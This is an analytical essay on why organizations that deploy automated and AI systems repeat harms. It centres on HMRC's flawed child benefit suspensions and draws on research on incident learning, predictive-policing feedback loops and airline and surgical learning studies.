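# Why organizations that deploy AI repeat the same harms

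## What counts as a repeated harm, and what learning from it requires

In 2023 Simon Pilbrow, a supermarket worker from near London, took his family to Vienna for five days and flew home. In October 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit, a state payment to parents who live in the UK. He pointed out in The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* that HMRC's own payroll records would have shown he was living in the country.

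HMRC made roughly 14,000 mistakes of this kind in one scheme, after making the same mistake on a smaller scale the year before. Police forces, employers, hospitals and insurers also use automated systems to decide whom to stop, hire, treat or cover. Some of the resulting errors recur after the organization, or a similar one, has had a chance to learn from them. Whether a recurrence shows a failure to learn depends on what counts as the same harm and on how much the system was used.

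The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system on or for people, whether or not it built the system. The developer built the system or a main part of it. In the child benefit scheme, HMRC was the deployer. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, comes closest to a developer because it matched HMRC's list of claimants against airline passenger records.

An AI incident is an event in which the use of an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, though whether to include near harms is disputed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harms, while the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. The wider definition is more useful for studying how organizations learn, because a near miss,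 a failure that someone caught or that by luck did no harm, is often the least damaging warning a deployer will get.

"AI system" also has a wide sense here, covering simple automated rules as well as machine learning. A definition limited to machine learning would leave out many benefits scandals, including HMRC's scheme, which used plain data matching. HMRC maintains that the scheme involved no automated decision-making, because staff decided each suspension. But simple rules and machine learning lead to harm in much the same way. A system flags people in bulk, officials act on the flags, and the people flagged have to prove the system wrong.

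### Three kinds of repeat

In a same-deployer repeat, an organization causes the same kind of harm again with the same system. HMRC wrongly stopped payments in a 2024 pilot and again when it rolled the scheme out in 2025.

In a successor-system repeat, an organization replaces a failed system and the new one fails in the same way. For example, a city might scrap a fraud score that wrongly flagged tenants who moved often, then buy another that uses the number of past addresses.

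In a cross-deployer repeat, one organization causes a harm that another has already caused in public. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is considering using the same travel data. If it cut off claimants who had merely cancelled a flight, that would be a cross-deployer repeat.

The existing term closest to "repeated harm" is "variant". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) defined a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. They wanted to spare editors of the AI Incident Database from writing a new entry each time one face-scanning system misidentified someone. But variants can occur with no time between them, and an organization needs time to learn from a harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates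 the difficulty of counting incidents with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were falsely accused of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record one incident or one per family. The database would show no repeats or a great many depending on that choice, but neither count would show whether the Dutch authorities learned anything.

A better test is whether the later harm came after the deployer knew of the earlier one, or could have known with reasonable effort. HMRC's rollout meets this test because HMRC presented its evaluation of the pilot in April 2025 and began the rollout in August. The figures below come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, except for the last row, which is calculated by division.

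| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check before any suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, later cleared as eligible | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Cleared, as a share of suspensions | 39% | 59% |

The 527 cases in the second row were near misses. Airline data had marked these parents as absent, but staff found evidence of British employment before stopping any money. These cases gave HMRC reason to expect trouble if it dropped the employment check, but it dropped the check for the rollout. A later, simplified check cleared 5,327 of the suspended claimants. If HMRC had removed those cases at the start, about 48% of suspensions would still have been mistaken, so the missing check explains only part of the rise. Some of the remaining suspensions counted as mistaken may have been correct,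 because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and a few ineligible claimants probably got through.

### The five steps of learning

To learn from a harm, an organization has to notice it, trace it to the system, change something that matters, keep the change, and pass it on to others. Research on workplace accidents suggests how easily such a process fails. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) surveyed Dutch safety professionals for *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* and analysed 303 complete responses. Of the respondents, 65% thought their organization investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned its response well, 51% that it carried out the plan well, and 38% that it evaluated the result well. Multiplying the four shares gives just under 8%, which the paper treats as the portion of possible learning that organizations use.

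That figure is uncertain because it rests on opinion and because the multiplication assumes that doing well at one stage has no bearing on the next. If the same well-run firms did well at every stage, as many as 38% could complete the whole chain. The ranking of the stages is easier to believe than the combined figure, and it shows that the last stage, checking whether the fix worked, is the weakest.

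Managers' choice of what to measure can keep an organization from noticing a harm. HMRC tracked losses prevented and ineligible claims found, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It had foreseen that the scheme would catch some eligible parents and expected them to bear a "small additional administrational burden". On that view, 1,411 mistaken suspensions were tolerable, and HMRC judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. A harm can also go unnoticed because the people affected do not complain, often through no fault of their own. HMRC ended the payments of parents who never answered its letter, so it probably counted eligible parents who gave up as ineligible claimants it had correctly caught.

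After the complaints arrived, HMRC took months to establish its error rate. It told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then lowered the figure to about 60% in March, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

Tracing the harm to the system depends on investigators, and on developers who tell deployers what they have changed. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines on safety investigation, lists analyses that stop at direct causes as a symptom of failure to learn. An analysis that concluded only that the travel data were wrong would be an example. HMRC knew from the outset that the data recorded intended journeys and could not establish residence by themselves. But it discovered only after the rollout had begun that the Home Office's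 matching now looked back five years, instead of the twelve months used in the pilot. The longer window made it more likely that a parent would be flagged for a trip taken before the child was born.

Senior managers and budget holders decide whether anything important changes. In the three companies that Drupsteen and colleagues studied closely, priorities depended mostly on the time and money available, and the more complex underlying causes often went unaddressed. HMRC's second rollout, which began in March 2026, brought back the payroll check, but that check cannot clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up the majority of cases according to The Detail. HMRC also now gives parents a month to reply before it stops their money, which probably matters more. The payroll check corrects errors within the old procedure, whereas by giving parents a month to reply, HMRC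 no longer assumes that it may suspend payments first and ask afterwards. These changes roughly match what theorists call single-loop and double-loop learning, respectively.

HMRC failed most plainly at keeping the change, since it had the safeguard and gave it up. Experienced compliance staff had run the payroll check in the pilot. When such staff were not available in time for the rollout, HMRC used temporary workers and judged the check too complicated for them. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop it as an opening step, and the scheme had no single senior owner whose approval they needed. Anyone who inherits a system and is short of time or money can drop a safeguard without meaning any harm. The new safeguards have only been tested lightly so far, because HMRC restarted at 50 new cases a week and moved to 100 in April 2026, compared with more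 than 5,000 in the busiest week of the first rollout.

A lesson spreads only if the organization that learned it shares it and others accept that it applies to them. Lawyers and press officers can keep the details private, and officials elsewhere can decide that their own scheme is different. Oversight bodies may not get the information either. The cross-government board that approved HMRC's use of the travel data had no rule requiring HMRC to report changes it made after the pilot, though the board has since introduced an annual check. HMRC has shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions and with the government's anti-fraud authority. Private companies share such lessons less often. McGregor (2020) launched the AI Incident Database, arguing in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they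 have no collective memory of them.

### Counts and rates

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The count is the product of how often organizations use AI, how often a use does harm, and what share of the harms reach the database, so the rise does not prove that nobody is learning. Growth in use could produce the whole increase with no change in safety. So could more attentive journalism, since the database relies on published reports and is weighted towards English-language media and prominent cases. The counts for past years also change as editors add old incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

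Suppose a deployer uses an AI system 1,000 times in its first year and harms 10 people, then uses it 3,000 times the next year and harms 15. The number of people harmed has risen by half, while the rate has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. The total may be the right figure for deciding whether the system should exist at all, but the rate is the place to start for the narrower question of whether the deployer is getting better at avoiding harm.

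A lower rate of harm is only initial evidence that a deployer has learned. Suppose it records 10 harms in 1,000 uses one year and 15 in 3,000 the next. The rate has halved, but with so few harms, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the underlying risk had not changed. The mix of cases may also have changed. If the first 1,000 uses were hard cases that the deployer repeats in the second year with the same 10 harms, and the additional 2,000 are easy cases with 5 harms, the overall rate halves even though the deployer has learned nothing.

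A rate also needs the right denominator. HMRC stressed that its errors affected a very small number of claimants. They affected about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive child benefit, but 59% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped.

Police face scanning shows the same gap. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, or 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police had about the same rate per face in a pilot at London stations, with one false alert from some 330,000 faces. But that was the only alert the system produced, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), so the error rate per alert was 100%. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert,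 though a passer-by might care most about the rate per face.

Between the pilot and the rollout, the number of mistaken suspensions rose tenfold. Their share of all suspensions also rose, so HMRC cannot defend itself by pointing to growth.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Few deployers publish figures as complete as HMRC's, which became public only because of an audit. Most of what researchers know about repeats comes from public inquiries, court cases, performance studies, audits and incident databases, and from older statistical work on industries such as aviation. Incident databases have the broadest coverage but the least detail. They draw on news reports, so they capture what organizations disclose or what courts, regulators and journalists expose. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) cautions that they are not a complete record of the repairs organizations make in private. A deployer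 that quietly fixed its system can therefore look the same in these databases as one that did nothing.

Almost no randomized trials have tested prevention measures. Experiments on how people respond to a system's advice assign individuals to tasks, but they do not assign deployers to different audits, liability rules or complaint procedures and then count the harms that follow. Some trials would not be hard to run. HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants for its pilot. It could have randomly split the parents flagged by the data into two groups, suspended payment immediately in one and only after a month without a reply in the other, and compared how many eligible families lost money in each group.

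## Theories of why organizations fail to learn

HMRC knew after its pilot that 39% of the suspensions had been mistaken, and it expanded the scheme anyway. Researchers have offered several explanations for such behaviour, mostly from work on hospitals, newspapers, power plants and spaceflight. They disagree about where learning fails. The people in charge may never hear of the harm, or they may hear of it and misread it, blame the wrong person, or fix it too narrowly. Each explanation predicts which harms should recur, so each can be tested.

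### Problems that staff solve too quietly

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports 194 failures observed during 239 hours with 26 nurses at nine American hospitals. Most were mundane, such as missing medication or an ordinary meal delivered to a diabetic patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took enough for herself and her colleagues from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the people who supplied the linen had no way of knowing they had sent too little. The nurses handled 93% of problems like this, by getting what they needed and carrying on. Only 7% of their responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even counting brief mentions to a manager.

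The habit of quick fixes sustains itself because each fix removes the obstacle, so the ward appears to work. Fixes also took up 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift, which left less time for reporting. Nurses took pride in coping, and most of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Nine in ten of the nurses observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average, so laziness is a poor explanation. The researchers had picked all but one of the hospitals for a reputation for excellent nursing.

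When an AI system wrongly flags a benefits claim as fraud, an officer may clear the flag and open the next file without reporting the error. The claimant is unharmed, and the manager sees a case closed on time. If enough officers do this, the deployer never hears of its near misses. Some staff may not recognize a near miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 46 nursing units and found that only 33% of respondents identified near misses correctly. The intention to report them scored lowest of the aspects of learning measured.

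If Tucker and Edmondson are right, problems should recur less often where staff have time to report them and managers act on the reports. The researchers did notice that managers who were physically present were more likely to hear of problems. But if a deployer received many more reports and its failures recurred at the same rate as before, a lack of reports would not have been the main obstacle to learning.

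### Rare harms and familiar warnings

Even a manager who hears about everything that happens may have little evidence to learn from. If a system seriously harms one person in every 1,000 uses, a deployer that uses it 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations draw lessons from so few events. An organization's members need to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, but an interpretation that everyone can accept may still be wrong.

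As remedies, March and colleagues discuss studying each rare event in more depth and learning from events that nearly happened. But near misses are ambiguous. In the pilot, HMRC's payroll check rescued 527 parents, which was evidence both that the travel data were unreliable and that the procedure caught mistakes. An official reassured by the second point might conclude that the scheme was in good order.

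If organizations fail to learn mainly because they have too little experience of a harm, deployers should correct rare harms more slowly than common ones, and those that study near misses should correct rare harms somewhat faster than those that don't. If common harms persisted just as long as rare ones, scarce experience could not be the main reason. It cannot explain the child benefit scheme, where 1,411 mistaken suspensions provided plenty of experience to learn from.

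People can also stop heeding warnings that keep recurring. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles had returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that they mostly did so by following their normal procedures, and she called the process the normalization of deviance.

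Organizations may be prone to normalizing AI errors because many of them look like ordinary work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organizations absorb plausible errors into their routines before anyone sees them as hazards. Their perspective piece has no data on how often this happens, but a deployer's own records could show it. If normalization is happening, the error rate at which managers stop or investigate a system should rise after each period without a scandal. If that threshold stays the same, or if managers accepted a high error rate from the start, normalization is the wrong explanation. HMRC seems closer to the second case, since it expected in advance to catch some eligible parents.

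### Blame on the nearest person

When a harm is too public to overlook, the question is whom or what to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, and the technology keeps its reputation.

In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off whenever that software drove. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had looked down shortly before the impact. The driver's inattention may well have mattered, but replacing her alone would have left both technical weaknesses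 in place.

Elish writes about how the public and officials assign blame, so the effect on learning is an inference. If the inference is right, failures should recur more often after a deployer disciplines an operator than after it changes the system. Elish also describes a case in which operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame should therefore fall on operators mainly when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator had some sign of trouble.

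Bureaucratic harms usually emerge slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, so this theory probably explains less about benefits agencies than about cars or police stops. Human review could make it more relevant to agencies, because an agency that requires an officer to approve every decision has someone to blame, even if the officer lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight". Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, makes it more likely.

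### Fixes that leave the rule alone

Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of organizational learning in their 1978 book, which Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning* summarizes. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects an error and keeps its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it changes the policies, objectives or norms themselves. Argyris's *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) gives a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit as an example of single-loop learning, because it turns the heating on and off without checking whether 68 is the right temperature.

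Argyris argues that double-loop learning is rare because it threatens people. Questioning an objective means questioning whoever set it, so staff hide the errors that would raise the question, and then hide that they are hiding something. Managers who sense that they are getting doctored information tighten controls, and staff become more careful about what they reveal. Argyris mentions employees who watched an information system produce errors and let them through while the costs mounted. He also advised a newspaper whose senior managers hoped that a clearer structure and a new financial system would end their rivalries. After a year, some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system.

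Argyris includes audits among the tools organizations build for single-loop learning. An auditor who checks whether a fraud score meets its accuracy target can find many errors without asking whether the agency should stop payments based on a score.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, by Li and Zhao (2026), applies the distinction to organizations that use AI. Suppose a company tells its customer service system to show empathy to upset customers before discussing solutions, and a customer who only wants to know the size of a refund gets angrier. The company can add an exception for refunds, or it can conclude that the system should find out what a customer needs before choosing a response. Companies that only add exceptions will accumulate rules and keep meeting cases the rules do not cover. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents no data to test it. Li and Zhao also warn that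 permanent records of failure with names attached can discourage the candour that learning depends on, which is a problem for anyone designing an incident database.

Argyris's theory predicts that organizations will correct errors whose discovery threatens nobody, and leave alone those that expose senior people or violate the organization's norms. He allows one exception, when hiding a threatening error would be more dangerous than correcting it. Almost any counterexample could fit that exception after the fact. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to rank errors by how threatening they are before looking at which ones the organization corrected.

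Organizations can also fail to act on lessons when nobody is afraid to speak up. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) analyses 13 reports that software organizations published about their own system failures. The reports listed 50 lessons and gave at least one planned action for 29 of them, though some plans for the others may have been recorded elsewhere. The paper also describes a team at a large technology company that had grown tired of failures triggered by configuration changes. The engineers discussed the general problem openly, designed a tool to address it and sent the design to management. Five years later, nobody had started building it. Competing priorities explain this better than a culture of silence does.

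### Errors that leave no record

Selective feedback can hide errors from everyone in the organization, because the deployer records outcomes for only some of its decisions. In the preceding theories, someone in the organization could in principle see the error. Suppose an employer uses a screening system to choose 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the 100 do well. The 20 poor hires show up in performance reviews. But the employer's records would look the same whether 100 or 700 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well, however honest and well staffed its personnel department was.

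Lenders do not find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid, and courts do not find out whether the prisoners they kept in custody would have reoffended. Welfare agencies often miss their errors because the people affected give up. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 100 people's payments, 40 of them appeal, and all 40 win. An agency that counts successful appeals as its errors records 40. If it makes appeals harder and only 20 people appeal, its recorded errors halve while the harm stays the same or gets worse. HMRC risks a similar mistake in how it treats parents who never answered its letter.

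A deployer has to search deliberately to find these errors. The employer could hire a few applicants the system would have rejected, and the welfare office could visit a random sample of people who did not appeal. Both checks cost money and would probably produce evidence of mistakes that nobody had complained about.

### Two police districts with equal crime

Selective feedback does more damage when a system learns from records its own decisions produce. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show this with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there,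 the force adds another ball of the same colour. The force learns nothing that day about the other district.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The table shows one possible run, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing.

| Event | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Officer finds a crime in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
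| Officer finds another in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Officer finds a crime in B | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The crime in the second row was recorded in A by chance, since the officer was equally likely to start in B. But that record makes A more likely to get the next patrol, and so the next record. As the balls accumulate, each new one changes the split less, and the split settles at a level unrelated to crime. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting counts.

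With one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with at least three quarters of them. After the first crime in A, A's expected long-run share is two thirds, and A has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half. A long history does not help if it is skewed. If police start with 100 records in A and 50 in B because they used to patrol A twice as often, the split will probably stay close to two to one. If the force instead chose the district by tossing a fair coin each day, it would eventually learn that the two districts had equal crime.

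When the districts differ in crime, the result is more extreme. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, about 52% of patrols should go to B, but in the model B's share approaches 100%. This shift can take a very long time. B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 1.1, so from an equal start B's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B drew 90% of the patrols. Larger differences in crime speed up the shift. Discarding old records does too, because each new one then counts for more.

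Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations that did discard old records, using data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 57% of patrols should have gone to the busier district. The model sent nearly all of them there when it learned only from crimes that officers had discovered. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

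The proposed correction is to discount discovered crimes according to how often police patrolled the area. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. The force then discards 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. If crime is equal, A and B contribute records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. If crime is unequal, the remaining records reflect only that difference. A force could filter the data this way without changing the prediction software. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used at the time, predictions with the filter stayed near the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise, while predictions without it varied widely from run to run.

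The filter depends on assumptions that often fail. Officers must discover crime, and residents must report it, in proportion to how much there is, but reporting varies by area and type of crime. Adjusting one algorithm cannot solve the underlying problem with predictions based on crime reports, according to a column for the American Mathematical Society.

A more basic objection is that the urn model omits much of what determines where police patrol. Commanders also respond to emergency calls, staff shortages, local politics and their own knowledge of an area, and they can notice when a district seems overpoliced. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps only a count of crimes and that a richer system might use other information. The model therefore proves that a force can follow its data faithfully and never learn the true crime rates, but it doesn't show how much of any real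 city's patrol pattern arose this way. To find out, a force could add patrols in randomly chosen districts for a few months. Recorded crime should rise there, and if the loop is real, the system should keep sending more officers to those districts after the experiment ends. If patrols returned to their old pattern, commanders or other data would be breaking the loop.

### When repeating the harm pays

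All of these explanations assume, perhaps too generously, that the organization would prevent the harm if it understood it. A system might save an agency £5 million a year in staff time, cost it £1 million in complaints, and cause £8 million worth of hardship to people it wrongly cuts off. The agency would be £4 million better off, although society as a whole would be £4 million worse off. Unless the expected penalty exceeds the agency's gain, managers who care only about the budget will keep the system, and will replace it with something similar if a scandal forces them to scrap it.

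An agency that repeats the same harms may still be learning very well. In their later book *Organizational learning II*, Argyris and Schön accept that ordinary learning can be good or bad, depending on the values that define improvement. An agency that measures only money saved can get better at saving money every year while it harms more people.

Cost also helps explain some of the classic accidents. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers knew about it but chose not to shut down the reactor. According to Elish, they had also directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money. Operator error and confusing instruments also contributed to the accident.

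The hospital study is evidence that cost doesn't explain every failure to learn, because the hospitals themselves paid for much of the failure. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that a 200-bed hospital loses $256,000 worth of nursing time a year, and they argue that prevention would pay for itself. Hospitals had less incentive to act than that figure suggests, because nurses covered part of the loss with unpaid work. Even so, an organization that repeatedly wastes its own money is probably not doing so out of shrewd calculation.

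To separate inability from unwillingness, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different behaviour.

| Evidence | If the deployer could not learn | If it chose not to |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from before the repeat | Decision-makers lacked the error figures or misunderstood them | They had the figures and accepted the harm |
| Choice of errors to correct | It corrects equally visible errors at a similar speed, whoever they hurt | It corrects errors that cost it money first |
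| Better information, with costs unchanged | Repeats fall | Repeats continue |
| Higher costs for harm, with information unchanged | Repeats continue | Repeats fall |

Comparing errors is the most practical of these for a benefits agency, which can pay too much or too little. But the errors compared must be equally easy to see, because selective feedback also hides harms to other people. The result of raising the cost of harm is harder to interpret than the table implies, since a deployer that has to pay for its errors will probably look for information about them. One organization in Sillito and Pope's study put reliability above everything else after a series of six severe failures. A sudden improvement like that suggests that the organization could have done more earlier, though the failures also taught it something.

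An organization can choose to remain ignorant. If a deployer declines a cheap measurement of the harm it causes after someone has proposed it, its claim that it was unable to learn is weak. An organization may also be unable to learn because some of its employees are unwilling to speak, like those who let errors through in Argyris's cases. Investigators therefore have to establish who knew what, and whether those people had the power to change anything.

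HMRC's failure was partly one of information, because it discovered the longer matching window late. But it already had the pilot's error figures when it dropped the payroll check, so it must have known that the scheme suspended eligible parents. It would help most to know whether officials at the May 2025 workshop estimated how many more eligible parents would lose their payments without the check.

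## Statistical studies of learning after failure in other industries

Airlines, rocket operators and hospitals have kept records of their failures for decades, so researchers can check whether an organization does better after it has failed. Most published studies conclude that it does. That is hard to reconcile with Tucker and Edmondson's finding that nurses worked around 93% of problems and left the causes in place. Differences between industries may explain some of the disagreement, and a flaw in the statistics probably explains some of it.

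### Measuring learning in airlines

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US commercial airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident killed or seriously injured someone, or badly damaged the aircraft. An incident was a lesser event that affected safety or could have, so the data include near misses.

The researchers calculated the number of events per 100,000 departures for each airline and year. They then had to separate learning from the other things that make one airline safer than another. The twelve largest carriers had 1.2 events per 100,000 departures and the smallest regional airlines had 8.8, but lessons from past accidents probably don't explain the whole gap. A regression estimates several influences at once by finding the weights on an airline's size, age, profits, past events and other factors that best predict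 its event rate. The weight on past events estimates how much one more event changes the later rate among otherwise similar airlines, and researchers interpret a negative weight as learning.

Airlines with more events in the previous three years had lower rates afterwards, but the effect was tiny. One extra event in the previous year was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average rate of 4.07. The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and scored their variety as −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share of the causes. An airline whose events all came from pilot error scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. An increase of one standard deviation in variety within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase across events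 with 1.66 fewer.

Accidents with varied causes may help airlines learn because they make it harder to blame the pilot and look no further. One airline executive described two accidents within a year, one in which a pilot took off without de-icing the plane and another in which mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked further and found that the pilot and the mechanics had all been trying to save time because the company prized punctual departures. Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later, though the researchers could not tell whether the airlines stopped blaming pilots so readily or the pilots themselves learned more.

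They also found that an airline that had already had many errors of one type generally went on to have just as many of that type. The exception was accidents with a single cause, where each earlier error of a type was associated with about 16% fewer later ones. By this measure, airlines learned to avoid repeating simple failures but not complicated ones.

The largest carriers did not benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, but better technology or stricter regulation could also explain that decline. Haunschild and Sullivan had predicted something like this, reasoning that complex organizations are more political and compartmentalized and so make poor use of complicated information. If they are right, a national tax authority probably learns more like a major carrier than like a small regional airline.

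### Apparent learning in random data

Some of the improvement after a bad year is just the end of bad luck, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If an airline that averages three accidents a year happens to have six, it will probably have about three the next year and seem to have learned from the six. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that luck should have produced an apparent improvement after complicated accidents too, but they found one only after simple accidents. That is a fair defence of the single-cause result, but a weaker defence of the small general effect of past events.

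Changes in reporting can also look like learning, or hide it. The US aviation regulator introduced computerized surveillance in 1984, and airlines' reported incidents rose substantially. Recorded causes also became more varied, perhaps because investigators began looking for more of them. If technology was making flying safer at the same time, variety would look protective even if it had no effect. The researchers therefore analysed accidents separately, because they are hard to conceal, and allowed for differences between calendar years. They still found a benefit from variety after both checks.

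Studies that count an organization's successes and failures from the very beginning have a worse problem, because the usual regression routinely produces strong evidence of learning even when there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) shows this by applying the regression to computer-generated outcomes in which the chance of failure stays at 1%.

To see why, suppose a hospital's operations go success, success, success, failure. Throughout this stretch, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of successes rises. A new stretch begins only after a failure, so every stretch ends with one, when its count of successes is highest. The regression therefore links successes with failure. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression has to offset that link, and it does so by making past failures appear protective. Ordinary significance tests are also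 unreliable here, because they do not work properly on running totals that drift without settling around a fixed value.

The same paper applies the usual regression to American liver transplants. The regression finds apparent learning in the real data, but about twice as much in randomly generated deaths. The paper then uses a corrected test on about 111,600 transplants from 1989 to 2011 to check whether a death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same centre safer. If anything, the next patient's risk was 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 1.1%. A temporary problem at the centre could have contributed to both deaths. The corrected test also covers only the next ten patients, so it would miss learning that took a centre a year.

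This criticism is most damaging to *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which studied orbital launches from 1957 to 2004. Madsen and Desai concluded that organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer. But they predicted failures from running totals of past successes and failures, which is the design that finds learning in random data. Their other controls may have reduced the distortion, so the conclusion could still be right. The critique lists the airline study among those with a similar design, but that study is less exposed because it counted only the previous three years.

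Desai's comparison of two space shuttle flights is more persuasive than the regression. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), a piece of insulation broke off during a flight of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. NASA counted the flight as a success and did little to follow up the damage. Another piece later broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. NASA had received much the same warning both times, but a major investigation, with 29 recommendations, followed only after the second flight.

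### Learning from other people's failures

Surgeons may learn less from their own failures than from their colleagues'. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009, as they adopted a type of bypass surgery performed while the heart is still beating. The data cover 6,516 operations, and an operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital. The regression controlled for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

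| One standard deviation more of | Change in the surgeon's later results |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own failures | 76% worse |
| The surgeon's own successes | 46% better |
| Colleagues' failures at the same hospital | 37.5% better |
| Colleagues' successes at the same hospital | No clear effect |

The figure for colleagues' failures is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The illusion found in random data cannot explain the figure for a surgeon's own failures, because that illusion makes past failures look helpful. But if a surgeon began to receive riskier patients and the records didn't capture the added risk, that surgeon would have more deaths both earlier and later without having learned anything wrong.

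KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people assign blame. Surgeons can blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and a colleague's failures on something the colleague did. Surgeons with more past successes learned more from their own failures, perhaps because each failure threatened them less.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere later studied 307 bypass surgeons who operated at 133 California hospitals between 2003 and 2018. According to Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?*, these surgeons did learn from their own patients' deaths, but only up to a threshold, which was higher for those with greater perceived ability to learn. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), a review of experiments on individuals, similarly concludes that positive feedback reliably improves performance, while negative feedback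 often improves it less, has no effect, or even worsens it.

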